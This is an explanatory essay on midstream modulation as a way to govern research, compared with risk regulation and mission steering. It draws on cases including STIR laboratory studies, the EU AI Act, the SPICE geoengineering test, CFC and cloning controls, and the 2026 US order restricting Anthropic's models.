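A study lasting 33 months is too long to repeat in many laboratories. Fisher and the political scientist David Guston led STIR to test whether the approach would work elsewhere with less time and labour. In the original plan, ten doctoral students from nine universities would each study two laboratories in similar fields but different places, usually different countries. According to Grantome's copy of the final report, there were 30 studies in 13 countries, each ideally lasting twelve weeks. The scholars were free to experiment with the protocol, and eight of the 30 studies did not use it to structure the collaboration. Results differed between laboratories, and some scholars who used the protocol became critical of it.

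Yaddanapudi and colleagues used the current format with early-career researchers on a large German COVID-19 project. The scholar first interviews each participant about the social side of their work, including who has a stake in it. The two then hold twelve weekly sessions using the protocol. In each session, the participant chooses a coming decision and the scholar guides them through the grid, returning to earlier boxes when a later answer changes them. The session ends with a debriefing in which the participant checks the scholar's notes and interpretations and can correct them. After the last session, the scholar asks the first interview's questions again and adds some follow-up questions.

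The scholar analyzes the notes during the twelve weeks, so what they notice in the third week can affect what they ask in the fourth. They label passages as de facto, reflexive or deliberate modulation, and look for sequences in which a participant moves from one to the next. To guard against seeing only what they hope to see, the scholar compares the session transcripts with the interviews and their own observations, records their choices about method, and has colleagues question them.

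Asking the same questions before and after the sessions makes changes easy to spot. One participant in the German study first said that project partners and companies had a stake in the research, and twelve weeks later added people in public spaces. But by then a participant has a fair idea of what interests the interviewer, and may give a broader answer without thinking any differently in the laboratory. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how similar researchers' answers would have changed over the same months of the pandemic without the sessions. Changes in what people do are better evidence, when the scholar is present to see them.

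The rule against suggesting preferences to participants probably prevents lecturing, but it cannot make the scholar fully neutral, because the scholar still chooses which answers to follow up. In Colorado, for example, an observer with no interest in safety might have taken the word "messy" as small talk.

The scholar also needs to understand enough of the science to recognise decisions. Fisher and Guston describe how Christine Luk, who studied physics laboratories in the United States and China, took a graduate physics course and met weekly with its instructor, who also directed the American laboratory. Shannon Conley started with almost no knowledge of genetics and learned to carry out the polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA. Her skill at the bench earned the geneticists' trust, which let her ask more searching questions. Fisher and Guston advise scholars against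 presenting themselves as ethically more enlightened than their hosts, who are often suspicious at first. One participant had feared that the visitor was there to enforce unhelpful ideas of "ethics".

Such preparation is harder to fit into a lighter version of the format. In the German study, the scholar met all five participants in person for their first sessions and toured their workplaces, including high-containment laboratories. The participants were spread across the country, so three of the five continued by video. One of the five dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. On a video call, the scholar could observe a participant's tone, mood and expression but very little of the laboratory. This matters less for someone deciding how to present results to the public than for someone handling chemicals. A scholar on a video call would have heard the Colorado researcher call ferrocene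 messy, but would have had to rely on the researcher's account of the new setup and disposal method.

Whatever the setting, the researchers decide whether to change anything. The scholar can't stop an experiment, require a safer material or report a refusal to anyone who could overrule it.

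## How it differs from risk regulation and from direct steering

The most obvious difference between midstream modulation and the older ways of governing technology is that an embedded scholar has no authority over the laboratory. In risk regulation, outsiders with legal powers identify possible harms and make binding rules to limit, test or forbid whatever may cause them. In direct steering, an authority tries to set the direction or pace of a technology by funding, ordering, suspending or prohibiting a line of work. Regulators and funders can both penalize researchers who refuse, but midstream modulation works only if the researchers choose to change their work.

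The table compares the three approaches. Its main example of risk regulation is the European Union's AI Act, and its main example of steering is mission-oriented research funding, in which a government pays for research towards a goal it has chosen instead of leaving scientists to propose the topics.

| | Risk regulation | Direct steering | Midstream modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Legislators and regulators | Governments and research funders | Researchers and engineers, sometimes with an embedded scholar |
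| When | Mainly when a product reaches the market, though some duties reach back into development | Mainly before work begins, or when an authority halts it | While the work is going on |
| On what knowledge | Harms that people know about or can reasonably foresee | A judgement about which goals are desirable and achievable | Practitioners' knowledge of their own work, and the considerations they come to notice |
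| With what sanction | Fines and bans | Loss of funding, or prohibition | None |
| Toward what goal | Keeping particular harms acceptably low | Reaching or preventing a chosen outcome | Better-considered decisions, with no fixed outcome |
| What counts as success | Companies comply and harm falls | The mission reaches its goal, or the unwanted work stops | Researchers take more into account and sometimes decide differently |

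Real policies mix these approaches. The US nanotechnology act of 2003 was mainly a steering measure, but Congress also used it to ask for something like midstream modulation. The EU AI Act is mainly risk regulation, but some of its rules leave engineers much to work out themselves.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The law sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk. The EU prohibits the nine practices at the highest level, which include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps a bank decide who gets a loan, as well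 as AI with a safety function in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, so that people know, for example, when they are talking to a machine. The law leaves everything else largely unregulated. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter because one model can have thousands of uses.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the legislation by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out these duties. Under Article 9, a developer must manage risk throughout the system's life. This means identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimating them (including under foreseeable misuse) and adopting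 measures against them. The developer must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control whatever remains and inform the people who will use the system. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires developers to check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For example, a company that trains CV-sorting software on an employer's past decisions would have to check whether those decisions favoured men.

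In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates that are now in force:

- **2 February 2025:** the first eight prohibitions.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** transparency rules, and the start of enforcement for the rules already in application.
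- **2 December 2026:** a ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and a deadline for certain older systems to start marking their output as AI-generated.
- **2 December 2027:** duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

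In December 2026, therefore, the company with the CV-sorting software does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, which legislators had set for August of that year. One reason is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff keep up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and calls the amendments mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. People who want strict rules also have reason to be unhappy, because employers can keep using unassessed software for another year.

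The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to the law's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, legislators wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The rules still affect development indirectly, since a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk system without having managed its risks during development. But the Act places no obligations on a team that abandons a system before release, or on a university group whose software serves only scientific research. A company that uses its own unreleased system for its intended purpose may still be covered, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a developer's own use.

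### Missions and moratoriums

The Apollo programme is the standard example of mission-oriented funding. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. Congress supplied the money, NASA divided the goal into contracts with specifications and deadlines, and the first crew landed in July 1969. Apollo's engineers made many midstream decisions about fuels, alloys and computer code, but they could not change the goal.

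Most missions have vaguer goals than Apollo's. Phelps and Fisher (2011), in *Legislating the Laboratory?*, sort the eleven activities in the US nanotechnology act into seven technical ones, three that promote economic success and one that concerns society. Under the economic heading, Congress asked for global leadership, industrial competitiveness and faster deployment. Nobody can say exactly when a country has achieved leadership in nanotechnology, so this mission's success is much harder to judge. Officials can tell whether they have spent the money and on which fields, but this only measures their effort.

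Direct steering can also mean stopping research. Before the act passed, the campaigning organisation ETC Group called for a mandatory worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology research and product development until scientists had agreed on ways to monitor and report on the work. It objected partly to how risk was regulated. Phelps and Fisher explain that regulators were treating nanoparticles as "substantially equivalent" to larger particles of the same material, so nobody had to run new toxicity tests. Yet people make nanomaterials largely because they behave differently from the bulk material. ETC Group had found a real gap in the rules, but its remedy was very broad. A moratorium would have stopped the Colorado laboratory's nanotube project whether the researcher was using the messy catalyst or the cleaner one.

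### What each approach can do that the others cannot

Regulation binds people who do not want to cooperate, whereas an engineer can dismiss an embedded scholar by saying "it's not our job". *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines for prohibited practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It also cites a European Commission estimate that compliance will add between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. A company that spent this voluntarily would be at a disadvantage against a rival that did not, but a rule makes both pay. Midstream modulation cannot remove this disadvantage, so it is probably easiest where the better option is cheap or, as with the Colorado catalyst, also helps the research.

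Only direct steering can start or end a whole line of work. Midstream modulation begins with an already authorised project, and weekly conversations in one laboratory will not create a national programme on clean water or close down a field. A method that helps designers make better-considered decisions is also of little use to someone who objects to the purpose of the technology, such as a new weapon.

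Modulation can influence choices that no rule-maker or funder foresaw. A rule has to specify a category before anyone can apply it, and the categories in the AI Act have already needed changes. The Commission's 2021 proposal divided AI systems by level of risk, and the Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment banned "nudification" apps when they were already in circulation. An engineer who notices a problem at the bench can respond the same afternoon, but can also ignore it without any regulator knowing that there was a choice.

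The approaches can strengthen one another. Article 9 obliges developers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and the developer's own engineers usually know best what is feasible. An engineer who has considered only one design may sincerely say that nothing safer is possible, just as the Colorado researcher could at first think of no catalyst but ferrocene. If regular questions about alternatives led the engineer to a safer design, the legal duty would become more demanding without any change in its wording. The duty would also give the engineer a better case for asking a manager for two more weeks to reduce a risk.

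### Other methods that work during development

Several other methods bring social considerations into research before a product exists. They differ from midstream modulation in whom they involve, the scale of research they cover and whether they are meant to produce a particular result.

Constructive technology assessment, the Dutch approach from which the word "modulation" came, brings more people into design than midstream modulation does. Its organisers might invite a sensor's developers to a workshop with hospital buyers, nurses, patients and a regulator to work through scenarios of how the device could succeed or fail. A nurse there can raise an objection that the developers would never have thought of. In a typical midstream modulation study, nurses and patients are absent, and their interests come up only if the researcher or the scholar thinks of them. But the workshop ends, while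 an embedded scholar is still there the following week, when the developer has to choose a component.

Real-time technology assessment works on the scale of a research programme or a whole field. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed it in 2002, and Guston later led STIR with Fisher. Social scientists working alongside a scientific programme study how society dealt with comparable technologies, map current research, follow public opinion and develop scenarios of possible effects. They report their results while scientists can still use them. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University adopted this approach and also ran the STIR programme. The two fit together fairly well, since an assessment produces findings about a whole field and the decision protocol gives individual researchers an occasion to use them.

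Value sensitive design, which began in computing and has mostly been applied there, aims to make a technology support the values of the people it affects. Designers identify those people and what they care about, study how these values apply in practice, and examine which technical features help or hinder them. A scholar practising midstream modulation in its usual form does not try to move the technology in a particular direction. *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries* (Palmeros Parada, Asveld and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier description of midstream modulation as a way to "stir" the research process without trying to "shape" it.

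Palmeros Parada and colleagues combined the two methods. In the first half of 2017 they followed five junior designers at Delft University of Technology who were planning a biorefinery, a facility that turns plants into fuels, chemicals or materials, for a student business competition. It would make a biodegradable plastic from Brazilian sugarcane. In three two-hour workshops, two of the designers and a researcher listed the people and organisations that the facility might affect and identified their values. Over the following weeks the researcher interviewed the two designers four times, using a version of the decision protocol. The researcher asked much the same questions about alternatives, considerations and outcomes, but now related them to the values from the workshops. The researcher took no part in the calculations or the decisions.

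The workshops changed how the team understood its product. The designers had started out thinking that a biodegradable plastic was good for the environment. Environmental organisations pointed out in their publications that producers advertise such plastics as sustainable but do little to make sure they break down, and the team learned that some persist for a long time unless the conditions are right. The designers then considered licensing their process to other companies, partly because a licence could include terms on disposal. They decided against it because it was too risky in a competitive market and would require secrecy until they had applied for a patent, which conflicted with the openness that the project's scientists wanted. Instead, they chose to look for customers who could ensure that the plastic degraded. They had found little encouragement at the competition to worry about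 this, and one designer recalled being asked there why the team cared where the plastic ended up, as long as people paid for it.

The study also gives some evidence on what happens when social considerations conflict with the success of the project, a question that the Colorado catalyst case left open. The team had planned to burn the fibrous waste from the sugarcane for electricity. During the workshops they realized they could also make plastic from this waste, and so use less of a food crop. They looked into this but went back to burning the waste, because they doubted their own expertise and feared for their chances in the competition. Their final report recommended the plastic option for future research. Palmeros Parada and colleagues found that when no compromise was available, the team tended to put its own priorities first, especially technical feasibility, and then tried to serve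 the losing value elsewhere in the project. They still class the decision about the waste as deliberate modulation, because the team seriously researched the alternative before rejecting it. Someone worried about food prices might give that research less credit, since the team kept its original plan for the waste. The project was also only a design on paper, and the designers spoke directly with only some of the groups whose values they were trying to respect.

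Responsible innovation is a broader framework that can include all of these methods. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) define it as taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation. They ask researchers and their institutions to do four things: anticipate possible effects, reflect on their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion and respond to what they learn. Midstream modulation contributes mainly to reflection and, when a decision changes, to response. It does much less for inclusion. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, which Fisher and Guston wrote with Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, gives a similar account and also calls for reflection on the purposes of research as well as its products. A funder, a university or a government can use its own powers to practise responsible innovation, whereas midstream modulation needs somebody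 who is doing the research.

### A nanomaterials company

Phelps and Fisher studied a small company where regulation, steering and modulation were all present. Rocky Mountain Nanomaterials (a pseudonym) had grown out of research at a university in Colorado and employed four scientists with doctorates. From April to August 2009, a STIR scholar attended the weekly project meetings and met two of the scientists individually each week, often starting from the decision protocol. Phelps and Fisher sorted the non-technical influences on the company's decisions into four kinds: economic considerations, intellectual property, relations with the university, and environment, health and safety. The economic influences far outweighed the rest, although safety was the only subject every participant mentioned.

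One new opportunity required hydrazine, a toxic compound used in rocket fuel. The scientists knew that the US workplace safety agency was looking at its toxicity. They asked how to handle it safely, and one of them agreed to find out from its largest producer. This is better described as de facto modulation than as compliance. It resembles compliance because a regulator was in the background, but Phelps and Fisher mention no rule that required the scientists to ask the producer. These scientists already considered safety when they planned their work, so the scholar did not have to introduce it.

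Funders had successfully steered the company towards "green" technology. Renewable energy was a priority for both Colorado and the federal government, and it interested investors and customers. "We can raise money with green", one participant said, and another thought that carbon credits could be a "cash cow". At a project meeting on the same day, a participant asked of one such opportunity, "How green is it when it uses nasty precursors?" A funder reading the proposal would see a clean-energy material, but the chemists knew which chemicals they would need to make it. Modulation could add something to steering here, but Phelps and Fisher do not report that anyone changed the precursors.

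Wider issues, such as who would have power over the technology and who would benefit from it, usually came up only when the scholar raised them. The scientists did not consider these issues when comparing options, though Phelps and Fisher do not think they were avoiding them. Over the months, the conversations moved from single decisions to the industry and society at large. The case therefore supports the descriptive claim that social influences already affect technical decisions, and it offers some evidence of growing awareness, but no evidence that a scholar can redirect a company. Phelps and Fisher aimed to classify the influences, and they left open whether the commercial and precautionary aims of the nanotechnology act help or hinder each other in practice.

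### The SPICE balloon test

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) investigated whether people could cool the Earth by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The UK's public research councils funded it with a £1.6 million grant. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned a field test in which they would pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon. They wanted to learn how the balloon and its tether behaved. The water would not have affected the climate.

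The funders did not let the test go ahead automatically. They set up a "stage gate", a review that the team had to pass during the project. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an independent panel assessed the team's answers to a set of criteria and advised the research councils whether to allow the test and on what conditions. Stilgoe and his co-authors, who worked alongside the project, helped to design the criteria. The team had to show that:

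1. it had identified and managed the risks of the test, and they were acceptable;
2. the test complied with the relevant regulations;
3. it would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to others;
4. it had described the possible future uses and effects of the technology, and would review them as new information came in;
5. it had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought about those uses and effects.

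In 2011 the panel was satisfied on safety and compliance but wanted more work on the other three criteria, and the research councils postponed the test. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported the delay that autumn and noted that the test was expected to be environmentally benign. An ordinary safety review would probably have let it proceed.

In May 2012 the project's leader, the Earth scientist Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled the test. One reason he gave in a personal statement, according to Scientific American's *Canceled*, was the lack of rules for such experiments. Another was a patent application for the delivery technology by Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the project, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where SPICE began. *A charter for geoengineering* quotes Watson's description of "a potentially significant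 conflict of interest" and says that it was a decisive factor. Timing also mattered, because the results were supposed to improve the project's computer models and would be less useful the longer the team waited. Postponing the test again would therefore have amounted to cancelling it. *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* (Banks, 2012) reported that the rest of SPICE continued with laboratory experiments and computer simulations.

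The stage gate took place midstream, but it was direct steering because a funder set the criteria and could withhold permission for the test, which no embedded scholar can do. The steering was unusual because the last three criteria required the scientists to think about future uses and other people's views, as a scholar might have encouraged them to do. Any changes they made to the project as a result could count as modulation.

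The cancellation fits the definition of midstream modulation better than the gate does, because the people doing the research made the decision, largely for social reasons, and SPICE went on in a different form. In the pause in recombinant DNA research, by contrast, a committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. A sceptic could fairly reply that the SPICE team had little choice left by May 2012, since the test was already delayed and its scientific value was falling. Watson's public reasons do not show how much each pressure contributed.

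None of the five criteria mentioned patents. Hunt and Davidson had applied for a patent before anyone proposed SPICE, and the funders knew about the application before they awarded the grant, according to an article in The Conversation. The article adds that they wanted to protect their intellectual property, not to make money. But SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* recounts that some members of the team learned of the application only about a year into the project and worried that somebody might use the patent for commercial gain. The formal review had covered safety, law, communication and public opinion, but the issue that mattered most in the end was one the researchers raised among themselves.

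## The argument that distributed innovation limits control

The funders of SPICE could hold back a balloon because they were paying for it. Rip doubted that anybody has such a hold over a whole technology. If that is right, midstream modulation is more than a useful addition to regulation and steering, because it is about the most that a society can attempt. The case for this view draws on Rip, the economist Friedrich Hayek, the political scientist Charles Lindblom and Collingridge. Put together, it runs as follows:

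1. New technologies emerge from many people's local decisions.
2. No central authority has the knowledge to direct those decisions.
3. Even with the knowledge, an authority would lack the power, because rivals press on, several groups invent the same thing at about the same time, people evade restrictions, and technologies in wide use become hard to remove.
4. Direct control therefore tends to miss its aim.
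5. People inside research and development can still shift the process.
6. Modulation is therefore the better course.

"Control" here covers both regulation and steering.

Three cases are a fair test of the premises. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production, and later agreed to phase it out almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

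Human cloning is the second case. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has since produced credible evidence that a cloned human has been born.

The US government failed to control the spread of strong encryption software, which it classed as a munition and restricted from export. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Supporters later printed the source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

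### What an authority needs to know

Few people dispute that technologies result from many local decisions. Smith and Stirling (2006), in *Moving inside or outside?*, add that a technology already in use depends on the continuing commitments of many groups, including firms that profit from making its parts, households that rely on it and governments that want economic growth. But some stages of production and use depend on far fewer people than others. Thousands of manufacturers used CFCs and hundreds of millions of people owned a refrigerator, but fairly few chemical companies made the gases. The largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's output. Governments could therefore limit production and trade without dealing with every user. Encryption had no such small group of suppliers, since anyone with a copy of PGP could make another.

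Hayek made the best-known argument about knowledge in his 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. To run an economy, a planner would have to know which machine is idle today and which supplier has a surplus. Only scattered individuals know such things, and the facts change before anyone can collect them. Laboratories are full of this kind of knowledge. For example, a doctoral student in Colorado found ferrocene messy, and no official in Washington knew it.

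Hayek's argument supports modulation less than it first appears to. He thought scattered decisions add up to a good result because people learn from prices what others need. The price of CFCs did not include the damage to the ozone layer, so buyers and sellers could not learn about that damage from the price. Hayek also objected to detailed planning much more than to general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a government may prohibit poisonous substances or require precautions in their use.

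Lindblom was writing about government when he argued, in a 1959 essay on the science of "muddling through", that officials cannot list every value, option and consequence before they decide. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy and correct their mistakes in the next round of decisions. Genus and Stirling point to the other half of his account, in which the people affected by a decision keep pressing their interests and adjusting to one another, and so prevent the worst errors of central planning.

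Collingridge adopted both halves and also held, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that people cannot avoid error. If a government regards a decision as rational only when experts can fully justify it, experts come under pressure to hide their doubts. Genus and Stirling recount one of his examples, that of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Kehoe dominated the field so thoroughly that his findings determined the official safe exposure limit, which was wrong.

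These are good reasons to distrust anyone who claims to know the best design for a technology. Ruling out a particular harm takes much less knowledge. The diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol did not know how to clean a circuit board without CFCs, and did not need to. The treaty gave electronics engineers a reason to use their local knowledge, and they switched to water-based cleaning or changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

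The negotiators' ignorance still had consequences. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too. Britain's law on cloning had a similar gap. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the existing legislation on embryos did not cover cloned ones, because Parliament had defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. This is a clear example of Fisher and colleagues' complaint that rules are largely static and can fail to fit research as it changes. Correction is often slow, but Parliament closed this gap with a new act in under three weeks.

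### When an authority has the power

The argument's boldest claim comes from Rip, whom Fisher and colleagues quote as saying that science and technology have "quasi-autonomous dynamics" so strong that those who govern them "cannot do much more than try to modulate what is going on anyway". On this view, no single group can stop scientific and technological development.

Distributed innovation can limit control in several ways. A company that holds back may lose customers to a rival. Collingridge noticed that when rivals all expect the same future, they race to improve one design and stop exploring others. Genus and Stirling think his readers have neglected this effect of competition. Different inventors also tend to invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so stopping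 one of them would not have prevented the telephone's invention. Restrictions on information are easy to evade, as they were with PGP. Finally, Smith and Stirling point out that the companies and agencies with the money and skills needed for a change often profit from the present arrangement.

The makers and users of CFCs had reason to resist a phase-out, and some did. Governments overcame the resistance partly through the design of the treaty. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer had little to gain by moving abroad. Rich countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs. DuPont, which expected to sell substitutes, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Some evasion continued. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one of the gases. Other researchers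 traced much of these emissions to eastern China, and they fell again after the discovery became public. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the power to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Governments were strong in all four in the ozone case, and they had instruments that could detect illicit emissions in the air.

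Human cloning is weaker evidence that control can succeed, because the prohibitions may have stopped something that hardly anyone was about to do. Most attempts to clone mammals fail, often with dead or deformed offspring, and few people want a cloned child. Gene editing is easier, and rules have not always prevented it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, although Chinese guidelines prohibited this. A court sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred imitators.

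The encryption controls did not achieve their aim, and they caused some harm. To satisfy the export rules, American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad. In 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped the policy, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the weakened encryption.

Nobody has measured how often direct control fails. Writers on the subject choose their cases, as this section does, and a defender of regulation could choose others. The cases here suggest a more limited claim than the fourth premise. Governments seem to do reasonably well when they want to stop something that only a few people can make and that its users can live without, but badly when many people want it and it is easy to copy.

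### AI: few developers, many copies

Advanced AI has both sets of features. Training one of the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so few companies can do it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the US companies with a clear lead. But a finished model is a file of "weights", the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

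The US government made use of the first of these facts in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody within hours. The department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence by letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used that power to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

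David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right, anyone the order shut out could have used one of those models instead.

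The power shown by the order is hard to reconcile with Rip's premise, since one letter removed two of the world's most capable models in an evening. OpenAI also limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites a report that officials approved a general release on 8 July. The think tank argues that the country now has de facto licensing of new models, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

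The order also illustrates the problem of knowledge. Rozenshtein warned that export controls on a model might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that two weeks later the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says both models were back in general use on 1 July. It adds that the government still had not published its framework for new models in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covers. The episode may also have had commercial costs. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could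 switch it off.

The order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that once a developer has published the weights, it has lost control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among those that have published weights.

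Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo had matched a level that Fable 5 reached in June, while no closed model had reached Kimi's score before Fable 5.1. Kimi must therefore have outscored Fable 5 when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, less than five months after the Commerce Department's letter.

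The gap depends on what one measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months. The June order concerned cyberattacks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer delay for cyber abilities. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger.

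An authority that restrains the leading companies therefore gains some months. The delay can be valuable if software makers use it to repair the flaws that a new model can find, but it achieves little if nobody acts. To gain more time, a government would have to act before a model is published. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and advanced chips are an obvious candidate. American officials have less room to restrict the weights themselves. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to doing so, and Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Rip's premise is therefore wrong for the most advanced models when they first appear, but it increasingly holds for the same abilities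 half a year later.

### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma, which is much less well known than the dilemma itself, was to choose technologies that people can correct after a mistake. He did not conclude that society should leave the choice of technology alone and work on the people in the laboratory.

Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's answer. A decision is "corrigible" if people can find out that it was wrong and correct it. Its "control cost" is low if the correction is cheap. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they fail. He also wanted to keep several technical options open so that a society never depends on one. The best option is a technology that is insensitive to error, so that a wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have.

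Electricity supply shows how the criteria work. A country that relies on a few very large power stations must order them many years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they err on the high side. The extra supply then encourages people to use more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Using many small generators would sacrifice some economies of scale, but planners could add them a few at a time and stop if demand failed to appear. From studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, he listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

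Genus and Stirling admit that the qualities Collingridge valued sometimes compete. A model that stays on its developer's servers is highly corrigible, as the events of June 2026 showed, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But open-weight models keep more options open and reduce everyone's dependence on three companies and one government. Collingridge would have had reasons to favour either kind of model.

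In their 2018 rereading of Collingridge, Genus and Stirling shift the emphasis from control to accountability. On their account, Collingridge judged innovation less by its predicted results than by features people can inspect now, such as whether the process is open, moves in small steps and can be reversed. He also thought learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". Genus and Stirling conclude that "the most responsible way to govern innovation is by democracy itself".

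This poses a difficulty for midstream modulation. Genus and Stirling insist that reflexivity must be a public practice, not just private self-questioning, and a weekly conversation between a chemist and a visiting scholar is fairly private. They also worry that responsible innovation can come to focus on how to carry out a chosen line of research, with little attention to whether it was the right one. But their alternative has gaps, some of which they acknowledge. Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it. Small reversible steps also poorly suit a problem like climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

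Even if direct control usually fails, it does not follow that modulation is better. A society could instead avoid technologies that it cannot correct, as Collingridge recommends, or confine its rules to the few points where they work.

### Does the argument undercut modulation too?

If a technology emerges from thousands of decisions and no government can redirect it, it is hard to see how one chemist could. A well-meaning laboratory also faces every obstacle in the third premise. Competitors can take up the design it abandons, and another group may already have invented the same thing. The problem of knowledge applies to researchers too. A researcher knows more than an official about catalysts, but may know no more about how millions of people will use the product, and probably knows less about that than the users do.

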